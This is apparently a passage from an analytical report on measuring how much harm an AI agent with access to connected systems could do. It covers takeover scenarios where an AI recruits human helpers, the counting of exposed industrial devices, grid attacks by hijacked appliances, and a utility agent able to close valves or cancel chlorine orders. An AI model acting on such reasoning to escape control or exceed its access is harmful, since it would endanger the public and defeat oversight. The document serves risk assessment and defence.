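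The weakest part of Yudkowsky's scenario is that a single unskilled helper completes the physical work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, most beginners failed even with a full laboratory and weeks of practice. The trial doesn't refute him, because a far more intelligent adviser might design easier steps or choose a skilled helper, but it suggests that hands-on skill is harder to replace than he assumed. It is little evidence against Karnofsky's scenario, which relies on skilled allies in ordinary roles. That scenario depends more on whether the copies could earn enough to cover their expenses and keep their servers running, which the models of 2025 could not yet do reliably.

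Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up well where one organisation grants access and can see what the access is for, as a water utility can with its pumps. It is weaker if each helper sees only a small part of the plan, because a contractor asked to close a valve cannot tell that the request is unusual. The argument also assumes that people will keep withholding access when sharing it saves money. Stein's evidence on this is mixed. Developers have moved quickly towards tools that can act, but most of those tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than the pattern elsewhere would predict. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does in the financial system.

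The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation. This doesn't settle whether an AI could recruit accomplices, because agreeing with a chatbot about a policy is much easier than breaking the law for it. But many of the jobs on the list would require only people who do ordinary work for money, not accomplices.

No single grade, therefore, marks the point at which control is lost. An AI that can send messages and pay people can get a lot of physical work done, but the helpers who are hard to replace can still stop it if they notice and act together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a compatible view of how systems should be designed. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

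### The EU's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sorts AI systems by their intended use. Its high-risk category brings duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. It covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, and a separate list of uses. Here is how the main entries on that list correspond to the grades:

| Listed use | Typical task | Grade |
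|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people from their faces | Reading |
| Education and employment | Scoring exams, ranking job applicants | Reading and record change |
| Benefits, credit and insurance | Assessing a claim, a borrower or a premium | Reading and record change, or transacting if the result binds someone automatically |
| Policing, migration and courts | Assessing evidence or an asylum claim | Mostly reading |
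| Water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Acting as a safety component | Reading or actuating |

Most of these systems read information about a person and produce a score. The Act treats them as high-risk because somebody will use that score to decide whether the person gets a job or a loan, even if the software does little by itself. It also bans some kinds of reading, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Both rules are strong arguments against any scheme that gives observation a score of zero.

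The Act's list barely covers transactions. It has no entry for software that buys goods, makes payments or trades shares, although other EU laws cover payment services and algorithmic trading. The list also leaves out biological misuse and loss of control, which the Act addresses through separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

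The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If the water utility were in the EU, the agent's bank login would not put it on the list, but its access to pump data might, depending on what the utility used the data for. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. An agent that the utility relied on to warn of dangerous pressure would therefore probably count as high-risk even if it could only read data, while one that used the same readings to fill in a monthly report probably would not.

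## When a count of connected systems overstates leverage

The water utility's register lists 12 controllers behind the equipment gateway. That number doesn't show how much harm an agent could do through them, because some may not carry out its commands and others may run equipment the utility could do without for a day.

Larger counts have the same weakness. Security companies scan the internet and count the addresses that respond like industrial equipment. Market researchers count installed devices, such as thermostats that people control from a phone. Stein counted published tools, many of which hardly anyone had downloaded. These are much easier to count than effects, so headlines and budget requests often use the counts as a measure of leverage.

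### From a count to an effect

Suppose a scan finds 10,000 devices that look like pump controllers, and someone has already removed the duplicates. Some of the devices will be decoys. Some of the real ones will refuse commands from outside, and an interlock will stop many of the commands that the others accept. Much of the remaining equipment will be unimportant, such as a pump for an ornamental fountain. With invented shares for each step, the count shrinks like this:

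| Step | Share that remains | Devices left |
|---|---|---|
| On the list, each counted once | | 10,000 |
| Real equipment | 80% | 8,000 |
| Accepts commands from outside | 30% | 2,400 |
| Lacks an effective interlock | 20% | 480 |
| Serves something important | 5% | 24 |

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If 60% of the devices that accept commands lack an effective interlock, instead of 20%, the result triples to 72. If each of the last three shares could be anywhere from half to double its stated value, the result could range from 3 to 192. The first share matters less because it can't exceed 100%. Even if the list contained no decoys, the result would rise only to 30.

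Each share also has to be calculated among the devices that remain after the earlier steps. Perhaps 5% of all pump controllers serve something important, but engineers usually fit interlocks to those first. The share among the 480 unprotected devices might then be 1%, which leaves about 5. If the important sites are instead mostly old ones that nobody has upgraded, the share might be 20%, which leaves 96. Even if 5% is correct for all controllers, using it here would give the wrong answer in both cases.

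### Decoys and changing addresses

Researchers and security companies put decoys, called *honeypots*, on the internet to watch how attackers behave. A honeypot can imitate a controller well enough to fool a scanner. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) estimates how many of the industrial systems visible on the internet are decoys.

Mladenov and colleagues started with data from Censys, a company that scans all of IPv4, the internet's older address system. They kept only the addresses that completed the opening exchange of one of 17 protocols that industrial equipment uses to communicate. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports through which different services can answer. Searching only for open ports that these protocols normally use would have returned about 23 times as many addresses, because unrelated services use the same port numbers.

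They then looked for signs of a decoy. If a reply matched known decoy software, for example by giving its default serial number, they classed the address as a decoy with high confidence. They assigned medium confidence if the address was in a hosting company's data centre, where a real pump controller would be out of place, or had more than 30 open ports. They assigned low confidence if the address was on a university network or had more than 10 open ports, and medium confidence if both were true.

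In April 2024, researchers found 139,876 addresses in 175 countries. They suspected that 20,342 of these, or 15%, were decoys. About a third of the suspected decoys were low-confidence cases, and without those the share is just under 10%. By January 2025, the suspected share had risen to about 25% of roughly 150,000 addresses.

The checks on the method were encouraging but limited. Mladenov and colleagues set up two decoys, and the method caught both. A large energy provider in northern Europe confirmed that a device they had judged real was real, and that it was online by accident. Among 1,612 decoys that imitated fuel-tank gauges and were identifiable from their replies, the data-centre and open-port signs alone would have caught 99.8%. But these decoys ran recognisable software, and a carefully built one on a factory's network, with a single open port, would pass as real.

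A real plant could also look like a decoy if it put enough services behind one address. In 388 cases an industrial device shared its address with an email server, apparently because a plant had put several machines behind that address. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) likewise warns that scanners can mistake decoys for real devices and vice versa.

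The share of decoys also varies widely around these averages. For one protocol, ProConOS, 92% of the addresses were probably decoys, whereas in Turkey only 32 of 9,709 addresses were suspected decoys with medium or high confidence. Two networks owned by Amazon held almost 40% of the world's medium- and high-confidence decoys. Someone with a list of data-centre addresses should therefore discount the total by far more than 15%, while a utility checking its own addresses should hardly discount the total at all.

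Counting each device only once is difficult because internet providers reassign addresses. Only 68% of the addresses that Mladenov and colleagues judged real in January 2024 appeared again in April, along with 45,106 new ones. The researchers think most of the equipment was the same. Adding the new addresses to January's 110,217 would give about 155,000 real systems, although neither scan found as many as 120,000.

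The study doesn't show how many of the real systems would accept a command, because completing an opening exchange only shows that a device supports the protocol. The unsure answers in the SANS survey suggest that owners may not know either.

### Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions

Counting an agent's actions can exaggerate its power, just as counting devices can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public programming interface. Only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

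Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgements by reading each tool call and its context. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the customers' data, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude often couldn't tell whether an action was real. An agent's order to trade shares might have been part of a test, and a person might have reviewed it afterwards in software Claude couldn't see.

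The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of tool calls, not of agents. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same few files dozens of times. An agent that looks up three invoices and makes one irreversible payment contributes only four calls. Even at the 0.8% rate, an agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average.

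Irreversible actions are also not always serious. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but usually does no harm. A reversible action, such as stopping a pump, can still do harm. The figure is good evidence that most of what agents did in early 2026 was routine, but weak evidence about how much harm the remaining calls could do.

Anthropic also reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share of calls that are both irreversible and unprotected can't be calculated by multiplying 0.8% by the 20% without a safeguard, which gives 0.16%, because the two rates may be related. Developers may add safeguards mainly to agents that can take irreversible actions,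 or those may be the agents people have stopped supervising.

### Waterfall's count of physical attacks

A count of actual incidents avoids most of this overstatement, because each incident has already had an effect. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways and other security products to industrial sites, publishes such a count each year with the incident database ICS STRIVE. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) reports 57 cyberattacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

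Waterfall sells the kind of hardware its report recommends, so it has an interest in alarming readers. But the report lists every incident, so anyone can check the count, and opening with a 25% fall in incidents is unlikely to help sales. Peterson (2026), in *Number of Cyber Incidents with a Physical Impact Down in 2025*, praises the report for opening with the fall. He is less impressed by its next claim, that attacks by states and political activists doubled. The combined number rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while activist attacks rose from 1 to 11. He considers all of these numbers too small for percentages to be useful.

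The choice of unit also makes a big difference. The previous year's report showed a 146% increase in the number of affected sites. According to Peterson, most of the increase came from three incidents that hit 600, 200 and 156 sites.

Ginter and colleagues count an attack only if it was deliberate, became public and had a physical consequence, such as a production delay, damage or an injury. They leave out hospitals and telephone networks. They do count attacks that reached only office computers but still halted production, as at Colonial Pipeline. They say their total is certainly an underestimate. Of the public accounts of the 2025 incidents, 65% didn't explain how the attack had affected operations.

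The 57 attacks are a poor basis for estimating how often exposed industrial systems are successfully attacked. Dividing them by the roughly 120,000 systems that Mladenov and colleagues judged real gives about one in 2,000 a year, but many of the attacks probably never touched an exposed controller, and one attack can hit hundreds of sites. The count also depends on what attackers want. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who says that organised criminals want money and have little interest in causing physical harm. A small number of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are difficult.

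The number of systems attackers reach can be a poor guide to the effect they have. In one incident that Ginter and colleagues left out of the total, attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland in December 2025 and damaged control equipment, but the electricity kept flowing. Poland's national cyber response team concluded that the sites were too small to affect the national grid even if all of them had stopped generating at once.

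### Whether hijacked appliances could black out a power grid

A grid must balance supply and demand from second to second. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below normal, which is 60 hertz in North America. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Extra demand also sends more current through the transmission lines. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may then fail too.

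In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them on together. To show how much power this might involve, they counted two one-kilowatt air conditioners for each of an estimated 17.5 million North American homes with smart thermostats, for a total of 35 gigawatts, or 7% of peak US demand in the winter of 2017.

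The 35-gigawatt figure is based on the number of installed devices, with almost nothing subtracted. It assumes that the attacker controls every thermostat and that every air conditioner is off beforehand, since one that is already running can't add its full kilowatt. Soltan and colleagues mention Mirai, a network of about 600,000 hijacked devices. If each had been a thermostat controlling two air conditioners, the network would have added 1.2 gigawatts, or about 0.24% of the same peak. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might have only a fraction of the 35 gigawatts, but consider even that significant.

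Their simulations used far fewer appliances. In a simplified nine-junction model based on the grid of the western US, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. They estimated that this jump would take 90,000 air conditioners, or 90 megawatts, which means the model's total demand is only about 300 megawatts. The result shows how a shortage can spread, but it is little evidence about the real western grid, which is vastly larger.

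In a model of Poland's grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise in demand, equal to the load of 210,000 air conditioners, caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that these results left out protections that grids already have. The most important is *under-frequency load shedding*, which automatically disconnects blocks of customers, except critical ones such as hospitals, before the frequency falls far enough to disconnect the generators. In their simulations, it had disconnected 5% of demand by the time the frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, 15% by 58.9 hertz and 25% by 58.3 hertz.

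They tested load shedding on the same nine-junction grid by raising demand by 15%. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected and the grid lost power. With it, the frequency stabilised once 15% of demand was disconnected, and every generator kept running.

Huang and colleagues also treated overloaded lines differently. They say the Polish simulation removed a line as soon as it carried more than its rated capacity. Real lines can carry an overload for a while, although they heat up and sag. Huang and colleagues calculated how long a protective switch would wait before disconnecting a line:

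*T* = 0.14 × *T*ₚ ÷ ((*I* ÷ *I*ₜₕ)^0.02 − 1)

*T* is the delay in seconds, *I* is the current, *I*ₜₕ is the current above which the switch starts to respond, and *T*ₚ is a setting the operator chooses. With *I*ₜₕ set at twice the line's limit and *T*ₚ at 0.05, a line carrying 1.9 times its limit never disconnects, one carrying 2.2 times its limit disconnects after about 3.7 seconds, and one carrying three times its limit disconnects after about 0.9 seconds.

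They then simulated a grid in North America with more than 5,000 junctions. Its operator did not allow them to name it. The main comparison is between the two large simulations:

| | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Poland, summer peak of 2008, 3,120 junctions | Unnamed North American region, over 5,000 junctions |
| Air conditioners needed for 1% more demand | 210,000 | 822,000 |
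| Frequency and line failures | Simulated separately | Each affects the other |
| Overloaded line | Fails at once | Fails after a delay, if above twice its limit |
| Result of 1% more demand | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand is lost | Frequency dips to 59.875 hertz and no line is overloaded |

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, much larger attacks with more than 8 million air conditioners could trigger load shedding or split the grid into separate islands, each more vulnerable to the next fault. None of the simulated attacks blacked out the whole system.

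Their model is more realistic, and it makes a nationwide blackout from a 1% rise look unlikely on a well-protected grid. But Poland's grid may have had less spare capacity on that day in 2008, which could explain some of the difference. Setting the switches at twice the line's limit is also generous, because Huang and colleagues note that a hot, sagging line can touch a tree and fail. Outsiders can't check either point on a grid whose name and layout are confidential. Load shedding also leaves people without electricity, even if it saves the rest of the grid.

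Both groups assumed that the attacker controls all the appliances at once. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the appliances are spread evenly across the grid, which is reasonable if the attacker has broken into one popular brand, but less so if the attacker picks the location. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah later questioned whether existing protections would be enough against an attacker who knows more about the grid. Cardenas had also worked on the 2019 study, so he was partly revising his own conclusion.

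How much an attacker could learn about a real grid then matters. *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019) notes that nobody had yet carried out such an attack, and that earlier models assumed an attacker who knows everything about the grid. Those models therefore describe a worst case rather than predict what would happen.

Soltan and colleagues came somewhat closer to their critics' view in a follow-up paper, *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*, which proposes ways to run generators so that a sudden rise in demand overloads no lines. For lines that can tolerate a temporary overload, it also works out in advance whether operators could clear the overload in time. The dispute largely doesn't affect one of their original results, because that result doesn't depend on equipment failing. In their simulation, a 5% rise in demand at peak hours raised the cost of generating electricity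 by 20%, because the operator had to buy power from expensive reserve generators.

### Whether discounting makes people complacent

A utility that has lowered its count from 10,000 devices to 24 may stop worrying too early. The fall in physical attacks could also reassure people too early. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter attributes it partly to arrests and the collapse of a major supplier of criminal services, and he expects the criminals to recover. Companies may also have become more reluctant to disclose attacks, for fear of being sued if they get a detail wrong.

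Safeguards sometimes fail, and as with a reused password, it matters whether one fault defeats several at once. In the invented funnel, 1,920 of the devices that accept commands have an effective interlock. If one interlock in 50 has broken without anybody noticing, the 480 unprotected devices become about 518, and the final number rises from 24 to 26. If instead half of the interlocks are software from the same supplier and a single flaw disables that half, another 960 devices lose their protection and the final number rises to 72. A discount for safeguards therefore needs a second calculation that assumes the most widely shared safeguard has failed.

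Even a small number of remaining devices can be serious, for example if each of the 24 controls the water supply to a hospital. The discount reduces how many devices could cause harm but doesn't make any one of them less dangerous.

But treating all 10,000 devices as equally dangerous leaves less time to check each of the 24. With 1,000 hours of engineers' time, an organisation could give each device six minutes, or give each of the 24 more than 40 hours. It would have to spend some of that time finding the 24, and should start with the quickest checks, such as whether a device is real. It should keep the original count beside the reduced one, with the evidence and date for each discount. If a test later shows that an interlock doesn't work, it can add those devices back to the reduced count.

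### The utility's 12 controllers

Before the utility installed its one-way link, the office agent could reach all 12 controllers through the gateway. The engineers had installed them, so none were decoys, and the register listed each one once. But nine of them accept remote commands only after someone on site has turned a panel switch to "remote", so the agent could have commanded just three without anyone's help.

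Suppose the first of the three runs the pump that fills the tank with the working float switch, where staff would have several hours to respond if the pump stopped. The second runs a spare pump that is rarely needed. The third moves a main valve with no limit on its closing speed, so a single bad command could burst a pipe within seconds. If staff ever have to remove the one-way link, the valve is the first thing to protect, but they could not tell that from the register's figure of 12.

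The other nine still need attention, because engineers sometimes leave a switch at "remote" when they finish a job. If each switch has a 10% chance of being in the wrong position on a given night, there is about a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the nine is open to commands. The agent could also book a contractor to turn a switch. The control room can reduce both risks by displaying the position of every switch and sounding an alarm when one stays at "remote" after the engineer has signed out.

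## When a count of connected systems understates leverage

The equipment gateway is one of the 40 connections in the water utility's register, but it led to 12 controllers before the utility installed its one-way link. Another of the 40 is the buyer's account at the parts supplier. Suppose the supplier also sells the chlorine that all eight of the utility's stations use to disinfect water. The agent could then affect every station by canceling the standing order for chlorine, without sending a command to any machine.

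A small count of connected systems can understate an agent's leverage if many other systems depend on the ones it reaches. The same can happen if many machines share a password or a source of updates, if many systems act at the same time, or if one tool gives access to many others.

### Hubs

A *hub* is a system on which many others depend, so one change there affects all of them. Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims and payments between insurers and medical providers, is a hub for American healthcare. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter its network through a remote-access portal, then locked its systems with ransomware. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress that the portal did not require a second proof of identity. The company disconnected the affected systems, and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the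 country had to wait for payments.

Change Healthcare would be a single entry in a hospital's list of suppliers. A hospital could send its claims through a competitor, but only after setting up new links with insurers, and some practices ran short of cash before they could switch. UnitedHealth lent providers money to help them through the delay.

An attack on one buyer can also affect many other businesses. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that a cyberattack halted the car maker's production for five weeks from 1 September 2025 and affected 5,000 businesses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit that classifies such incidents, put the cost at £1.9 billion.

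Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) bears more than half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. That leaves less than £950 million for the others, or under £190,000 each on average. Losses probably vary widely, since a small firm that sells mainly to JLR has much more to lose than one with many customers. Some suppliers also had to wait for money JLR already owed them. More than three weeks into the shutdown, JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had increased its computing capacity for invoices and was working through a backlog of payments.

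The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that UK vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP in a month when GDP fell by 0.1%. The attack did not cause all of this fall, because restructuring at commercial vehicle plants also reduced output. But the 0.17 points cover only the vehicle industry, so they leave out any losses at suppliers in other industries, such as haulage.

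### Shared updates and passwords

On 18 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software for business computers, crashing Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet TechTarget reported that it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Microsoft attributes the broad effects to CrowdStrike's customers, many of which run critical services. If the same number of failures had hit Windows machines at random, many would have been home computers, and the disruption would probably have been much smaller.

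The outage was an accident, but it shows how much power an update channel carries. A company's register might list the channel as one connection, whether the company has ten computers or 50,000. An agent that could publish updates for a product like CrowdStrike's could reach millions of machines through that one connection. Releasing updates in stages reduces this power. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, and had checked them before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed.

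A shared password has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the utility's engineers use one password for the gateway and all 12 controllers, an agent that finds it in a single note has the login details for 13 systems.

### Many systems acting at once

Some harms begin only when several systems fail together. Suppose each of the utility's eight stations serves one district, and the utility has enough tankers to supply two districts by road. If *n* stations stop, the number of districts without water is:

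max(0, *n* − 2)

If one or two stations stop, nobody loses water, but if eight stop, six districts lose their supply. An engineer who assessed the stations one at a time would rate each one harmless.

The same problem can arise across organisations. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. He suggests that one bad update could cause related failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Each organisation's register would list one agent, and none would show that the agents could all fail at once.

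### General-purpose tools

A browser takes up one row in the register but works on every website where the agent has a login. Tools that operate a whole computer reach even more. Desktop Commander, one of Stein's examples, lets an agent use a computer through mouse clicks, which could open any program the account's user can open. Such tools account for most of the recent growth in downloads of tools that can act, so this kind of undercounting is probably becoming more common.

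Listing a tool once for each account it can use, as the utility does with the parts supplier, corrects part of the undercount. That doesn't work for a code runner. The useful number there is how many systems the agent's computer can contact, which the IT manager can get from the firewall's rules and a scan of the internal network.

### A bank that cannot send payments

Payments between banks are unusually good for measuring a hub's effects, because the central bank records them all. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee used records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, in *Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System* (2020). In 2018 Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it.

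Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that a cyberattack left one of these five banks able to receive payments but not send them for a whole day. Fedwire completes a payment as soon as it receives the sender's request, even if the recipient's computers are down, so money would keep flowing in and none would come out. For each day of 2018, they removed the attacked bank's outgoing payments, left everyone else's unchanged, and recalculated how much each other bank would have held in its account at the Federal Reserve that evening. They classed a bank as impaired if:

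balance < average of the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

For example, a bank that usually holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would be impaired below $8 billion.

On average, the attack impaired only 6% of institutions, but they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The largest banks pay each other so much that the failure of one mostly hurts the other large banks. The journal version of the study (2022) gives an average of 31% of the network rather than 38%, so "about a third" is a safer summary.

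An impaired bank has much less money to hand than usual but has not failed, and it might be able to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The main scenario includes no such help, so it may overstate the effects. In later work, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) found that the estimated impact was about 50% greater in February and March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, than in the rest of that year. It declined in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve injected large amounts of money. The timing is consistent with the idea that such support helps, though other things were changing that week.

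Other assumptions make the effects look too small. The main scenario assumes that banks keep paying as usual, but real banks might hold back money to protect themselves. When Eisenbach and colleagues allowed for this, the share of impaired banks barely rose, but the payments that banks withheld could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. Fedwire normally handles more than 30 times daily GDP, so this is less alarming than the comparison with GDP suggests. An attacker could also choose the day, and on the worst day for a given bank, the impact was about 63% above average.

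Eisenbach and colleagues ran two further tests that show how a list of the largest banks could miss large risks. They first assumed that all the banks using the same outside service provider were hit at once. For a provider with several large and medium-sized clients, this impaired an average of 60% of banks by assets. They then looked for groups of small domestic banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, that could together impair one of the largest institutions. Such a group existed on 9% of days. Adding US branches of foreign banks below the same size raised the figure to 72%.

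### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a simple rule for how much one sector matters to the whole economy. Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, states that for a small shock:

change in total output = (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the sector's productivity

If a sector's sales equal 2% of GDP and it loses 10% of its productivity, total output falls by about 0.2%. Sales include what the sector sells to other businesses, so a sector that many businesses depend on tends to have a higher ratio of sales to GDP. If this rule held for large shocks too, a company could rank its hubs by the size of their invoices.

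Hulten's theorem estimates how much a shock to one industry or firm affects total output from its sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why this estimate is often wrong. Electricity production and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem predicts that a 10% loss in either would reduce output by about 0.4%. But a shopper who finds Walmart closed can go to another shop, whereas a factory without electricity may have to stop.

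The difference depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two goods they use when the relative price changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.2, a doubling of electricity's relative price makes buyers use only about 13% less of it relative to everything else. In the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, where workers cannot move between sectors, total output *Y* compared with its normal level is:

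*Y* = (0.04 × *A*^((θ − 1)/θ) + 0.96)^(θ/(θ − 1))

*A* is the share of normal electricity output that remains, θ is the elasticity, and 0.04 is electricity's normal share of spending. The formula gives these losses:

| Elasticity | Output lost if electricity falls by 10% | Output lost if electricity falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 41% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10% | 50% |

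The first row is the limit of the formula as the elasticity approaches 1, and it matches Hulten's theorem if one measures the changes in logarithms. At an elasticity of 0.2, the theorem is still fairly accurate for a 10% fall but badly wrong for a 50% fall, because electricity's share of spending rises from 4% as supply shrinks. As electricity becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its use falls. At the same elasticity, losing half the supply would raise electricity's share of spending to 40%, so each further percentage point lost would do much more damage than the first.

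Baqaee and Farhi tested this effect on the oil shocks of the 1970s. Averaging the sector's shares before and after the shock gives a better approximation than Hulten's. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, an average of 4.7%. They estimated a 13% shortfall in oil production from how far it fell below its trend, so this figure is less certain than the spending shares. The original share gives a loss of 1.8% × 13% ≈ 0.23% of world output, and the average share gives 4.7% × 13% ≈ 0.61%. Even the larger loss is far smaller than those in the bottom rows of the table, perhaps partly because the world had several years to adapt.

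An energy shortage also does unusual damage because almost every industry uses energy. If only a few products needed electricity, consumers could buy others instead. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulation of the US economy, a large loss of productivity in oil and gas reduced total output much more than the same loss in retail, although the two sectors have similar sales.

In another simple version of the model, where workers can move freely between jobs, a shock to a company affects its customers but not its suppliers. JLR's suppliers, however, were harmed by losing a customer. Baqaee and Farhi note that the result doesn't hold if the economy has more than one kind of labour or equipment. A supplier with machines built for car parts can't easily use them for anything else.

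### Measures better than a count

Four measures come closer to a connection's leverage than counting it as one:

| Measure | How to estimate it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dependents | List who would have to stop or change their work if the system failed | Customer lists, contracts and interviews with staff |
| Time to find a substitute | Time a trial switch, or add up the steps for approving a new supplier | Stock levels, delivery times and results of drills |
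| Share of flow handled | Divide what passes through the system by the total | Records of payments, deliveries or water volumes |
| Systems behind one credential | List every system that accepts the login or takes the update | Account records, password audits and lists of installed software |

The number of dependents should include indirect ones. Suppose a bakery spends 5% of its revenue on electricity and 10% on deliveries, and the delivery company spends 20% of its revenue on electricity. The bakery's total reliance on electricity is 5% + (10% × 20%) = 7%. Economists do this calculation for a whole economy with a table, Ω, of what each industry buys from each other industry:

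Ψ = I + Ω + Ω² + Ω³ + …

The term I stands for each industry's own output, Ω for direct purchases, Ω² for purchases by suppliers, and so on. Governments publish such tables for industries, but a single company would need to ask its suppliers who supplies them, and some will refuse to answer.

The share of flow can be just as hard to obtain. Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* points out that assessing a financial network often requires records of individual institutions or transactions, which are not normally public. Eisenbach and colleagues had access to such records because they worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They also needed regulators' lists of service providers' clients to identify which banks would fail together.

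None of the four is enough alone. Thousands of people may depend on a system they could replace in a minute, such as a weather website. Another system may handle a tiny share of all purchases yet be the only source of a part that keeps a pump running. Even when we count the systems a credential can reach, we need to check what those systems do, as in the funnel that reduced 10,000 devices to 24.

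### Whether a hub's leverage fades with time

People find ways around a broken hub, so one could argue that these measures exaggerate its power. The economics partly supports this. In the bottom row of the electricity table, halving the output of power stations cuts total output by 50%. That assumes workers stay where they are. If they could move into electricity production at no cost, a halving of its productivity would reduce total output by only 3.8%:

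1 ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.5 + 0.96) ≈ 0.962

Companies within an industry are also easier to replace than the industry itself, as Baqaee and Farhi note. A country can't do without electricity, but it may manage without one power company if others have spare capacity. Change Healthcare had competitors, and its customers would have suffered much less if they could have switched to one of them in an afternoon.

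Recovery can be slow even if the repair is simple, because the work can grow with the number of machines. In the CrowdStrike outage, one faulty file caused all the failures at once, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to apply the recommended fix to each computer by hand, unless their organisation could automate it. If a company had 10,000 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes to fix, 20 technicians would need 125 hours each, more than three working weeks.

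Harm can also grow before it shrinks. A bank can cover one day's missing payments more easily than five days' worth, and when Eisenbach and colleagues extended their bank scenario beyond one day, the average shortfall of money across the system rose from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

ONS figures show that vehicle manufacturing, JLR's industry, took 0.17 percentage points off GDP in September but only 0.06 over the three months to September. The three-month figure is about a third of the September one mostly because it averages one very bad month with two others, so the difference is not evidence of a rapid recovery.

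The objection is a good reason to include a time with each estimate. A hub that could do great harm in the first hour but almost none after a day needs automatic protection. If a hub's failure becomes serious only after a week, it needs a replacement that staff can arrange within that time.

### The utility's gateway and its chlorine

Two rows of the register, each counted as one connection, look very different under the four measures. The figures for the gateway describe it before the one-way link, and the share of water is an assumption:

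| Measure | Equipment gateway | Buyer's account at the parts supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 12 controllers, three of which accept commands without help on site | Eight stations |
| Time to find a substitute | About an hour for an engineer to reach a station and run it by hand | Two to 21 days |
| Share of flow | 60% of the town's water | All of the chlorine |
| Systems behind the credential | The gateway, plus 12 controllers if they share its password | One supplier account |

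The gateway resembles the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, where a single machine held open sessions to 14 devices. The gateway is dangerous because its effects can arrive within seconds. The effects of the buyer's account take longer, but they reach every station, so the utility can't cover a shortage at one by borrowing chlorine from another.

The estimate of 2 to 21 days depends on what the supplier does. Suppose each station has 14 days of chlorine just after a weekly delivery, and the agent then cancels all future deliveries by mistake. Staff notice seven days later, when no lorry arrives, and have seven days of stock left:

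| How the utility gets more chlorine | Time needed | Days without chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier restores the order | 2 days | None |
| A second supplier, already approved, takes over | 5 days | None |
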